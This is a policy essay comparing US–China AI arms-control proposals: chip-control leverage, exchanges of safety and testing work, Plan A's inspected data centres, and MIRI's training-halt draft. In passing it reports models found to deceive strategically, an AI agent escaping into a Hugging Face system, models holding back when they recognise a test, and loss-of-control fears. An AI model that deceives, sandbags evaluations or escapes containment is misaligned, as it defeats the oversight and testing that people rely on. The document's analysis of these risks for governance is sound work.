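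This is a good argument against giving the controls away for nothing, which Mallaby does not propose. He and the leverage camp could both accept a treaty that eased the controls, and they disagree mainly about whether to tighten them first. McGuire goes further and would not sell chips at all. He compares selling them to helping a rival build nuclear weapons, which neither superpower did in the Cold War. But the controls are leverage only if Beijing believes it could get them lifted. If Washington intends to keep them whatever China signs, it will have to offer something else, and McGuire's plan offers a limit on American models.

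Effective Altruism Forum contributor alesziegler objects that a pause also requires trust, so governments that may want one should avoid hostile steps. alesziegler argues that the United States, as the stronger power, already has plenty of leverage over China but too little trust, and that easing the controls would win some back. McGuire answered in the debate that trust would not protect the United States if China used American chips to catch up. China has more people, data and energy, so it might then pull ahead, and he would not count on it to keep a bargain after that.

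### The case against any agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, the National Institute for Public Policy paper that accuses Beijing of intending to cheat, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject even a later bargain. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general capability, more like industrial strength than a missile. The same model can write a legal brief, write a phishing email and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could not cap the chip time, model weights, engineers or electricity that countries compete over.

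They also think Beijing likes the idea of AI arms control because China is behind. A rule that slowed everyone down would help the country that was behind, especially if that country planned to ignore the rule. McGuire, by contrast, says Beijing distrusts arms control as a tool of the strong. Both accounts could be true if Beijing welcomes rules that would mainly restrain the United States and resists those that would mainly restrain China.

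Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud services and skilled workers, and to develop AI as fast as it can. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing their argument about counting and capping.

That argument is persuasive against a treaty that tries to ban harmful uses of AI, but weaker against a cap on training scale, which limits the number of calculations whatever their purpose. It also fits badly with Dodge and Hochberg's own plan to deny China chips. American officials would have to track shipments through third countries, spot front companies and police rentals, and they would need many of the same skills to check a limit on chips under a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that denial is useful even if a tenth of the chips still reach China, whereas a hidden tenth might ruin a treaty. That distinction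 is fair, but the question then is how much cheating an agreement can survive, which they don't estimate when they call meaningful verification "almost impossible".

Their main historical example is about enforcement more than counting. After the First World War, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to act, so better inspectors would not have helped. The same problem could undermine any AI agreement, including McGuire's, which relies on China fearing an American response.

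Denial also works only for a limited time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American control of the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think it could be closer to ten if Washington enforced its rules properly. Once that control erodes, the United States could face a rival that makes its own advanced chips, and have neither an agreement with it nor any experience verifying one.

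Some doubts about an agreement would remain even if China intended to comply. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reprints questions from the policy writer Dean Ball. He asks who would decide that the conditions for ending a pause had been met, and what would happen if only one country thought so. He also asks whether Washington would have to stop American investors from funding AI in third countries, or take away researchers' passports to keep them from leaving. McGuire would face these questions too if his plan worked and Beijing agreed to talk about limits.

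### Whether pressure brings China to the table

In 2025, American pressure led China to negotiate, but China had leverage of its own. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the two countries reached a truce in June after each had imposed new export controls. China agreed to license rare earth exports, and the United States lifted its new controls and allowed licensed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. In late September, Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Two weeks later, China announced comprehensive controls on rare earths. McGuire expects China to have little leverage once it is far behind in AI, but China could still control rare earths that the United States needs.

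The November 2026 rule was another test, though a small one. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry condemned the rule in those words and promised to take necessary steps. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They were friendly in public but left the chip dispute unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). This supports McGuire against critics who say that tighter controls will end the talks. It does not show that tighter controls make Beijing more willing to accept limits, which one mild rule so close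 to a summit could hardly have shown.

Pressure might also make China self-reliant sooner, which would shrink the lead that McGuire wants to build. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the body through which Western allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, finds that the controls did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The controls also expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The study judges China to be a more capable target than the Soviet Union was, and today's allies to be harder to keep together than those of the Cold War.

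Supporters reply that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former Biden official who later joined Anthropic, says there is almost no chance of stopping China's drive to make its own technology. He asks where China would be today if it had American chips as well as its talent and energy. This is a strong reply to the claim that the controls caused the drive, but the controls could still have sped it up by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Even so, those chipmakers are so far behind that, for the next few years, China probably loses more computing power from tight controls than it gains from the extra effort.

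Even if the gap does widen, McGuire's own Cold War example suggests that a wider gap might not be enough to produce an agreement. In his account, the superpowers reached their first agreements because the Cuban crisis had frightened both of them, not because one had pulled further ahead. The United States had a large nuclear lead in 1962, and the Soviet Union spent the following years building missiles. The first agreement to cap both countries' long-range missile launchers came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

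China's behavior on nuclear weapons has been similar. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Beijing wanted steep American and Russian cuts before it would join nuclear talks, while it was rapidly expanding its own arsenal. China had been building for years by the time Xi met Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin for talks that covered nuclear arms, as described in Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). A single meeting is much less than a treaty, but China seems to have become more willing to talk as it grew stronger, the reverse of what McGuire expects in AI.

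McGuire could say that AI is different because the leader's advantage can grow so quickly. He estimates that model capabilities double every four months. In 1962 the Soviet Union could expect to catch up by building more of a weapon it already had, but a country two years behind in AI might see no way to catch up. If so, Chinese leaders might bargain sooner than Soviet leaders did, or take greater risks to avoid being left behind.

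### Whether a weaker China would comply

McGuire expects a weaker China to comply because it would fear getting caught. He also writes that an AI agreement would be impossible to verify today, so he must think better American models would change this, though he does not explain how. The models could help analysts search satellite images, intercepted messages and shipping records for hidden data centers, or break into Chinese networks. They would be less useful against a project that kept its chips underground and its computers off the internet.

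Tighter controls could also make a bargain easier to verify. Fist and colleagues suggest that if nearly all AI chips came from American chipmakers, the US government could keep a registry of buyers to support verification and intelligence work. A hidden project would then need chips missing from the registry. But pressure gives Chinese companies more reason to use Huawei chips, which the registry would not cover, and more practice at concealment. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. People who have learned to hide chips from export officials could also hide them from treaty inspectors.

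A longer lead would make some cheating less dangerous. If China were 24 months behind and secretly broke a limit for six months, the United States would probably still be ahead when it found out. With an eight-month lead, it might not be. This is one of the best reasons to apply pressure before bargaining, as McGuire proposes, and it holds even if pressure doesn't make China more honest. But if both countries kept to an equal cap, the lead would gradually disappear, because American developers would have to stop at the cap while Chinese developers caught up. To preserve the lead, Washington would have to demand stricter limits on China than on itself, and Chinese strategists already suspect that this is the purpose of arms control.

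### Whether the leader would still want limits

If the United States were two years ahead, it might no longer want a deal. McGuire told Mallaby that a larger lead is always better than a smaller one and that keeping the lead as large as possible should be the lasting aim of American policy. He does not name a point at which Washington should stop widening the gap and start negotiating, so an official who followed his advice could always find a reason to wait another year.

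The United States already leads China in AI, and Trump has shown little interest in binding rules. At the November summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call was not an offer to accept inspections, and a country that is behind has good reason to ask the one ahead to slow down. But McGuire's plan requires the leading country to be willing to restrain itself when it least needs to, and on this evidence Washington may be as reluctant as Beijing.

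There are two good replies. Anthropic argues that a large lead would let the United States be more cautious, because a few months of testing would not put China ahead. Fist and colleagues add that no lead will keep dangerous capabilities exclusive to the United States for long. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling tenfold or more each year, so Chinese developers would eventually face the same risks even after a long delay. Washington would then need their cooperation even if its own best models were far ahead.

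Theft could also erase the American lead suddenly. Fist and colleagues warn that American companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights, and they expect foreign governments to make theft a priority if an American model can do AI research by itself. The further behind China fell, the more such a theft would be worth to it. They would therefore start discussing verification methods with Beijing now, while Washington tightens the controls, rather than wait for the gap to widen.

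## The case for exchanging safety work and leaving chips out

Other analysts would leave chip controls to trade officials and have the two countries exchange only safety work. American experts might explain how they test a model for dangerous abilities, and Chinese experts would explain their methods in return. Supporters think such an exchange needs no separate concession, because each country is safer if the other's models are less likely to cause a disaster.

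This position is closest to what the two governments are doing, since the dialogue Bessent has described would cover testing methods and incident alerts. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's security studies center, proposes a joint technical working group on much the same subjects in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

### The proposals

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, rejects any "chips for safety" deal. Singer also considers a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition neither realistic nor desirable, and instead recommends narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks. The talks could begin with red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Each side would describe how it organizes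 these teams, but would withhold the prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data and any specialist knowledge of biology used in the testing.

Singer thinks such talks can go better than the ones in Geneva in 2024 because Chinese institutions now study extreme risks themselves. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution, tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical dangers in most of them and signs that several would deceive people strategically, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by Knight and Singer. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his own company's. The number of papers China produces each month on frontier AI safety also rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI, reported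 in Jewish World Review. Knight and Singer still think China lacks much of the technical capacity that would make an exchange worthwhile, so most of the useful knowledge might flow from the United States to China at first.

In a second Carnegie essay, published in July 2026, Sheehan calls for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and would share some of what it learns. Sheehan would share techniques that add far more safety than capability, arguing that if one made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt it. The percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has a unit for measuring safety, and a technique's side effects may be hard to predict. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly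 to make them safer, but this also makes them perform better.

Sheehan also argues that chips should be left out because making advanced AI safe is a complex problem that keeps changing, and officials who took it up only to get chips would do the work half-heartedly. If chips are all the Chinese side wants, Sheehan would walk away. This is a good argument against trading chips for a general promise to do more on safety. It is weaker against Mallaby's trade, because a developer can refrain from publishing a model's weights without being enthusiastic about safety.

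In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a US–China dialogue without bargaining. Neither side would adopt a safeguard or slow its developers in exchange for the other doing the same. Government experts would meet regularly to compare how they handle a short list of technical risks, such as hacking, help with building weapons of mass destruction, and defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop publishing open models.

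Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each leader already favored the policy, so diplomats negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. That method can produce only restraints that each government would choose anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. They would let experts work on keeping safeguards in place after someone downloads a model, which they call an unsolved problem. Mallaby would object that the talks left out the main danger.

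Disputes over chips could disrupt the exchange even if chips are left out of it. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (ChinaTalk, September 2026) that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The AI talks have survived one such shock. Despite the November chip rule, the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

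Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also polled 13 experts on 12 possible topics for the dialogue. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. They rated how likely the governments were to make progress on each topic and how much it mattered for reducing serious risks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The safety experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models and misuse by non-state actors also did well. The sample is small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but it suggests that people who have negotiated with Beijing doubt that even a modest exchange would make much progress.

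### What each exchange would reveal

Sharing safety work can give away dangerous capabilities or other secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined this risk in four areas. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on researching verification and writing shared protocols than on sharing infrastructure or testing models. The Carnegie and Brookings proposals, however, put testing first.

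Testing is difficult to share because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers now build this instruction into their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress toward it.

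Knight and Singer would have the two countries discuss how they test AI models but not the results. In their example, people with different levels of expertise try to make a dangerous compound in a laboratory, some with help from an AI model and some with only published literature. American and Chinese experts could compare the laboratory's security rules and suggest harmless substitutes for the compound, but would not explain how they got the model to help. Neither side would see the other's models or scores, so the exchange would verify nothing. It would, however, teach each side's experts to recognize a careless test, a skill they would need if they later had to judge a rival's report.

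Knight and Singer distinguish safeguards that sit outside a model from those that depend on its inner workings. The countries could discuss the first kind, such as content filters and usage restrictions, without exposing how they build their models. Engineers would learn how the other country's filters work but little that would make their own models more capable, though a detailed description might help someone evade the filters. These tools do least for open-weight models, which users can run without the filters. Safeguards that are harder to remove would have to be part of the model, and Knight and Singer would keep those methods out of the talks. An exchange about safeguards also would not show whether either country had installed them.

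Countries can also tell each other about accidents, perhaps through the incident channel they agreed on in September. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, speaking at a Brookings event, suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public. The recipient would learn that a model had failed and roughly how. A detailed notice might also reveal what the model can do or which systems it broke into, so the sender would have reason to be vague. Bucknall and colleagues say the rules would have to specify what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and who should receive which information.

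Countries that exchange incident notices can roughly check each other's honesty because some failures cross borders. If an American company found a runaway Chinese AI agent in its network and Beijing never mentioned it, American officials would know that Beijing had either missed the escape or hidden it. Xiao recalls a similar case in which an OpenAI agent got into a Hugging Face system during testing, and defenders contained it with help from an open model made by the Chinese developer Z.ai.

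Joint evaluation gives away the most, but it can verify a claim about a particular model. American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. Testers from a rival country would need the same kind of privileged access to the model and to the computers that run the test, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a hostile partner could compromise either. American firms would also give up more under equal access, since American testers can already examine China's open models without permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

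Research on verification is less risky because it aims to confirm facts that the owner has already declared. For example, the two countries might design a way to prove how much computing power a training run used without revealing anything else about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner might still learn sensitive details about the other's hardware, or build in a hidden flaw that would later let it fake compliance. To reduce this second risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders who find faults. The research would give both countries tools they had reason to trust, although they could not verify anything until there was a rule to check.

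### One test, two reports

Suppose both governments adopt a test of 100 hacking tasks and agree that a model that completes 20 or more needs stronger safeguards. Each country tests its own best model and sends the score to the other. The American developer reports 31 and the Chinese developer reports 12. The same doubts about the results would arise if the scores were reversed.

The Chinese report could be a lie. If the model really completed 31 tasks, 19 of its 88 reported failures were successes. American observers could pick ten of the 88 at random and watch the model try them again. If it performed as it had before, they would have about a 92 percent chance of seeing it complete at least one task that was reported as a failure. They could do this without seeing the model's weights or code. Researchers are also developing audits whose results outsiders can verify.

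A test run with too little effort would be harder to expose because the reported score would be true. The developer might report that the model completed 12 tasks after giving it only one attempt at each, when it would have completed 31 with better prompts and more attempts. Repeating the same test would produce the same score. American testers would have to try their own methods on the model, and they would risk showing the Chinese developer the techniques that Singer wants to keep secret. A sealed test environment could hide the prompts from the developer and the weights from the testers. Bucknall and colleagues cite early prototypes that keep test data private, but these are far from a system that two rival governments would trust.

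The developer might also have tested a weaker model than the one it planned to release. Inspectors could catch this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights taken at the test with one taken after release. Anyone could take the second fingerprint of an open-weight model from the published file, but Chinese inspectors would need access to the company's servers to take one of a closed American model.

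A model may also hold back because it recognizes the test, even if the developer did everything right. Sheehan said at the Brookings event that the two countries could exchange ideas about evaluating such models. One way to detect the problem is to examine the model's internals, but Knight and Singer rule out that access.

Sharing the tasks also lets developers train on them, and Bucknall and colleagues note that overlap between training data and test questions inflates scores. If the test measured refusals of dangerous requests, a model could learn to refuse the requests in the test and still answer others like them. Each country could reduce this risk by keeping some tasks secret until the day of the test.

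Even full access to the tested model would not reveal a stronger one that the developer had not declared. Inspectors would have to search data centers for it.

### Whether an exchange would slow the race

An exchange of safety work would not produce the limits on AI that McGuire ultimately wants. Both countries could become excellent at testing and still build more capable models as fast as they can. Kimmel adds that either government might use the talks to look responsible while stalling any binding agreement.

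Sheehan replies that ignorance drives part of the race. If leaders know nothing about the other country's testing, they will assume that country is sacrificing safety for speed. Regular talks could correct this assumption even between governments that don't trust each other. American experts can't take a Chinese official's word that a developer is testing for some danger, but after a few detailed questions they can usually tell whether anyone has thought seriously about it. In the hacking example, they could ask the Chinese testers how many attempts the model had and why they chose that number.

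This would help only if each side found what it learned reassuring. If American experts found that Chinese developers skipped important tests, or were closer to the frontier than US officials had thought, the United States might speed up its own AI development. Better information would also do little to weaken the wish to win. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

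Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that safety talks also benefit Washington by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to disclose less.

Supporters also reply that an exchange does not displace binding limits, because those are not available now. James Andrew Lewis of CEPA, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control is the wrong framework at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might enter the dialogue after the two sides gradually build confidence. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay in China Focus, describes how that could happen. Engineers from both countries would first agree on how to measure dangerous abilities,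 as aviation technicians agreed on measurements before governments decided how to act on them. Developers would then test each frontier model against the agreed standards before release.

The Cold War offers some support for this sequence. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expect that the United States and China will eventually need to verify each other's commitments, probably by tracking computing power. They recommend as a model the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. But those scientists knew which limit they were trying to verify, because their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests in 1974 and needed a way to check compliance before ratifying it, which they did in 1990. Without an agreed limit, American and Chinese experts could spend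 years improving tests that no agreement would ever use.

Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel may not be enough, in which case both countries would have to adapt quickly. They could adapt sooner if the exchange included verification research from the start. Harack and colleagues expect that research to take about five years, yet neither Carnegie essay nor the Brookings proposal puts it on the agenda.

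## The case for opening each country's data centers to the other

If the US and China only exchanged safety work, each government would still have to guess what the other country's developers were doing in their data centers. Two American research groups have designed agreements that would open the data centers to inspection. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let both countries keep improving their AI models at an agreed pace. A draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would require both countries to stop improving their models.

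Both groups fear superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and faster and cheaper too. They think companies racing to build it would probably lose control of it, so they ask for far more intrusive checks than a ban on open weights or a comparison of testing methods would need.

### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its plan as a story in which developers are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, and the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The project offers this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a co-author, explains that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

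The plan is mainly meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better successor faster than the last one did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, thinks there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

The two governments would start with new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so the governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed buyers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they did. The governments would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centers that draw as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help them find many of the others. Alexander reports that the project estimates this search would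 find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The governments would move those chips, and ship all new ones, to licensed sites open to auditors from both countries.

Alexander concludes that Washington could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips under audit, but that doesn't follow if the estimated 1.5 percent missing is a share of the world's chips. If China had a tenth of the world's chips and all the missing ones were Chinese, the missing 1.5 percent would be 15 percent of China's stock. The project does expect a small hidden stock, and calculates that such a stock would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

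Smuggling makes the search harder. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo points out that Beijing may not know where its companies' smuggled chips are. Chinese officials who sincerely wanted a deal might then be unable to prove they were hiding nothing. He therefore favors either properly enforcing the American chip controls or repealing them. Both McGuire and Mallaby could use this argument against leaving the controls as they are.

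There would be two kinds of licensed data centers. The first would only run finished models for customers, and slow connections between the chips would make these centers very inefficient for training. Customers' conversations there would stay about as private as they are now. All research and training would take place in the second kind. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that auditors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would work at each research site and make sure a log of everything done there was published.

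The project calls this "total research transparency". An employee of METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, describes it in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The public could see almost anything that a company's own researchers could see, such as training code and model designs. Outsiders could also run the experiments that insiders could. Model weights would stay secret, even from the company's researchers, and so would customer data.

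The METR employee worked on a recent report about the risk of losing control of AI. METR could ask the leading companies only questions that were obviously relevant to that risk, so it could not ask for a detailed description of a company's training process. Lawyers and publicists reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what METR published. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. Under Plan A, rival companies would see the blueprints, and they have both the expertise and the motive to point out a dangerous practice.

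The two governments would also set a ceiling on how capable models could be and raise it together. In the scenario, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models through the early 2030s, and people everywhere can use them. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the best human experts. They then use huge numbers of these models to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and can extend the pause if the work goes badly.

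### What each country would receive

China would learn how American models are made. Kokotajlo calls this "a serious concession to China" and says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. Chinese developers would also have time to use what they learned, because American developers would have to wait once they reached the agreed limit. Alexander describes the result as "an enforced tie", which is better for China than the race it is losing.

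In return, the scenario's deal would let the United States keep an advantage in compute. The project has no firm view on how large the advantage should be, and Kokotajlo expects negotiators to add or remove concessions until both sides accept. The METR employee thinks the advantage would probably shrink, since Plan A also restricts competition in compute. The United States would also learn what Chinese developers were doing, and could slow its own companies without worrying that China was secretly racing ahead.

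The scenario's deal begins with chips but eventually limits how fast each economy can grow. Once AI systems can do most human work, the authors expect output to double every year or faster, so a small difference in growth would soon upset the balance of power. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows 150 percent a year and China's grows 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of American to Chinese output would have risen about ninefold. The governments would therefore restrict this kind of growth to special zones that all of them could monitor, and cap it at one doubling a year.

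It is uncertain how much the United States would lose by publishing its algorithms. Chinese developers already copy ideas that American companies make public and distill American models, and Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence services have also penetrated those companies and are getting their secrets. If so, Washington would lose less by publishing than it seems, but Beijing would also gain less and have less reason to accept inspectors.

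Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo insisted on publication because auditors who visit once a month can miss things, and a company can mislead a few officials more easily than it can mislead every expert in the world. Negotiators could choose ordinary auditing and let American companies keep their secrets, but disclosing those secrets is the concession most likely to attract Beijing as well as the one most likely to offend Washington.

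Publication is also hard to reverse. If the deal failed after five years, China could expel American auditors the same day, but Chinese engineers would still know what they had read. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement on the forum LessWrong worried that a collapse would leave dozens of companies around the world able to build superintelligence, when before the deal perhaps only Anthropic could have. The AI Futures Project wants power over AI to be spread out because it fears that a single company or president could use superintelligence to seize control. An American official who saw the US lead in AI as a security asset would consider the same result a loss.

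### Why the authors expect Beijing to agree

Kokotajlo doesn't think China would sign today. Its leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and they probably believe that waiting helps them. He expects one of two things to change their minds. They might see enough incidents like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face to become afraid of AI itself. Or they might conclude that the American lead in compute will keep them behind until superintelligence arrives, and that reaching it even six months late would be intolerable.

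A critic on LessWrong doubts the second of these. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* accepts that American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but notes that China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity, industrial robots, drones and many other products. The critic isn't sure that the AI gap will grow, that eight months would be enough for the United States to dominate, or that Chinese leaders would notice in time if it were. In the critic's view, a "rising and confident power" would need to become very pessimistic within a few years to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

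Kokotajlo replied under the essay that this would significantly undermine the case for China wanting a deal. He added that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want one, since the country that is falling behind usually has more to gain. This is a fair answer if both governments can see who is behind, but not if each thinks it is winning. Kokotajlo concedes that China's leaders could also be wrong about their position until the United States reached superintelligence.

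Dave Friedman, who writes a newsletter, objects to the assumption that Chinese leaders only need to understand the danger. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he argues that they might understand it completely and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under international supervision. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security, and Plan A would expose sensitive research, constrain military projects and limit the Party's discretion.

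A commenter on LessWrong also noted that the scenario treats the American president, Congress and the heads of AI companies as separate actors with separate motives, but China as one actor. An agreement that made ordinary Chinese people much richer might still reduce the power of Xi and the officials around him, who would decide whether to sign. Another commenter answered that these officials would be in much greater danger if the United States reached superintelligence first. That is probably the best self-interested reason for them to accept the plan, but it would persuade only officials who expect superintelligence soon. Chan describes Beijing as more interested in using AI than in racing to AGI, which suggests that many do not expect it soon.

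### Who would decide what to ban

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model gain new skills after its release. That would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests, because a model could change after passing them. The research is public, so American experts notice it quickly. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but their American counterparts want to ban it. The two presidents take up the dispute, threatening and bargaining until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds American companies.

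The LessWrong critic thinks this example shows that Plan A is incomplete. The plan specifies how each country would monitor the other, and how each could destroy the other's new data centers if the agreement collapsed, but it gives no procedure for settling a disagreement before then. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce results that differ from those that power alone would produce.

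A procedure for raising the ceiling would be hard to add because it would also affect who gains. With only two members, a vote could end in a tie. If other countries had the deciding votes, Washington or Beijing might expect to lose most votes. The critic suspects that any rule acceptable to one would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

Kokotajlo answers that the authors debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He argues that even unstructured bargaining would improve on the present, when neither government can see what it should be bargaining about. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly although they had recently been near enemies and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. But those officials had a common enemy, whereas the two governments in the 2031 dispute disagree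 about whether there is a danger at all.

Regulators would also have a lot to judge. The project expects publication to slow research by itself, because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals can copy at once. But a commenter reports that Romeo Dean, a co-author, accepted on a podcast that publication might not discourage researchers enough, and that regulators would have to do most of the slowing. Another LessWrong commenter imagines an American agency of 200 people that receives a warning about a new Indian training method, along with complaints about biased European models and an ocean data center that harms fish. By the time the agency acts, several companies have copied the method. The commenter would rather have governments control chips and chipmaking machines, which are physical objects.

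### Stopping instead of slowing down

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft relies much more on physical limits of that kind. The institute, a California nonprofit, has warned for many years that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence until the world knew how to proceed safely.

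The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, well below what developers already use for their best models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under monitoring. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to move it to a monitored site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and in training it might run at 40 percent of that speed. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so one small cluster outside the monitored sites could not break the ban quickly.

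Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits, so the draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Plan A would instead publish such discoveries. Under the draft, a technical body would carry out the monitoring, overseen by a governing council of member states. People could keep using today's AI applications.

China would mainly get an American halt from this. American companies could no longer use their enormous supply of chips to build the system that Chinese leaders might come to fear, and the same limits and inspections would apply to both countries. Such a deal could be worth a lot to a government that expected to lose the race, but it would be worth little to one that expected to win or did not believe in superintelligence.

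The halt would also do less than Plan A to help China catch up. If both countries kept their existing models and neither could train a stronger one, the best American models would stay ahead, and American companies would have far more chips to run them on. Chinese strategists who suspect that arms control protects the stronger side could point to both facts. Washington might find the draft easier to accept because it would preserve the American lead and share no recipes, but American companies would have to write off much of what they had invested in building the next generation of models.

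The AI Futures Project calls an agreement to shut down AI development "Plan S." Kokotajlo takes this option seriously, and would consider switching to it if it proved more feasible and more stable than Plan A. His main objection is that a shutdown would eventually break down and the race would resume at full speed, with little progress on safety made in the meantime. A LessWrong commenter replied that the deal could include destroying the chip factories and their most advanced machines. Rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge models again might take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another agreement. But China is spending heavily to build its own advanced chip industry, and might not agree to destroy it along with factories that the United States and its allies had already used for years.

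### Monitoring mostly American sites

In a June 2025 scenario, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered a less symmetrical arrangement in which most of the monitored data centers would be in the United States, and China might receive older AI models or economic benefits as incentives.

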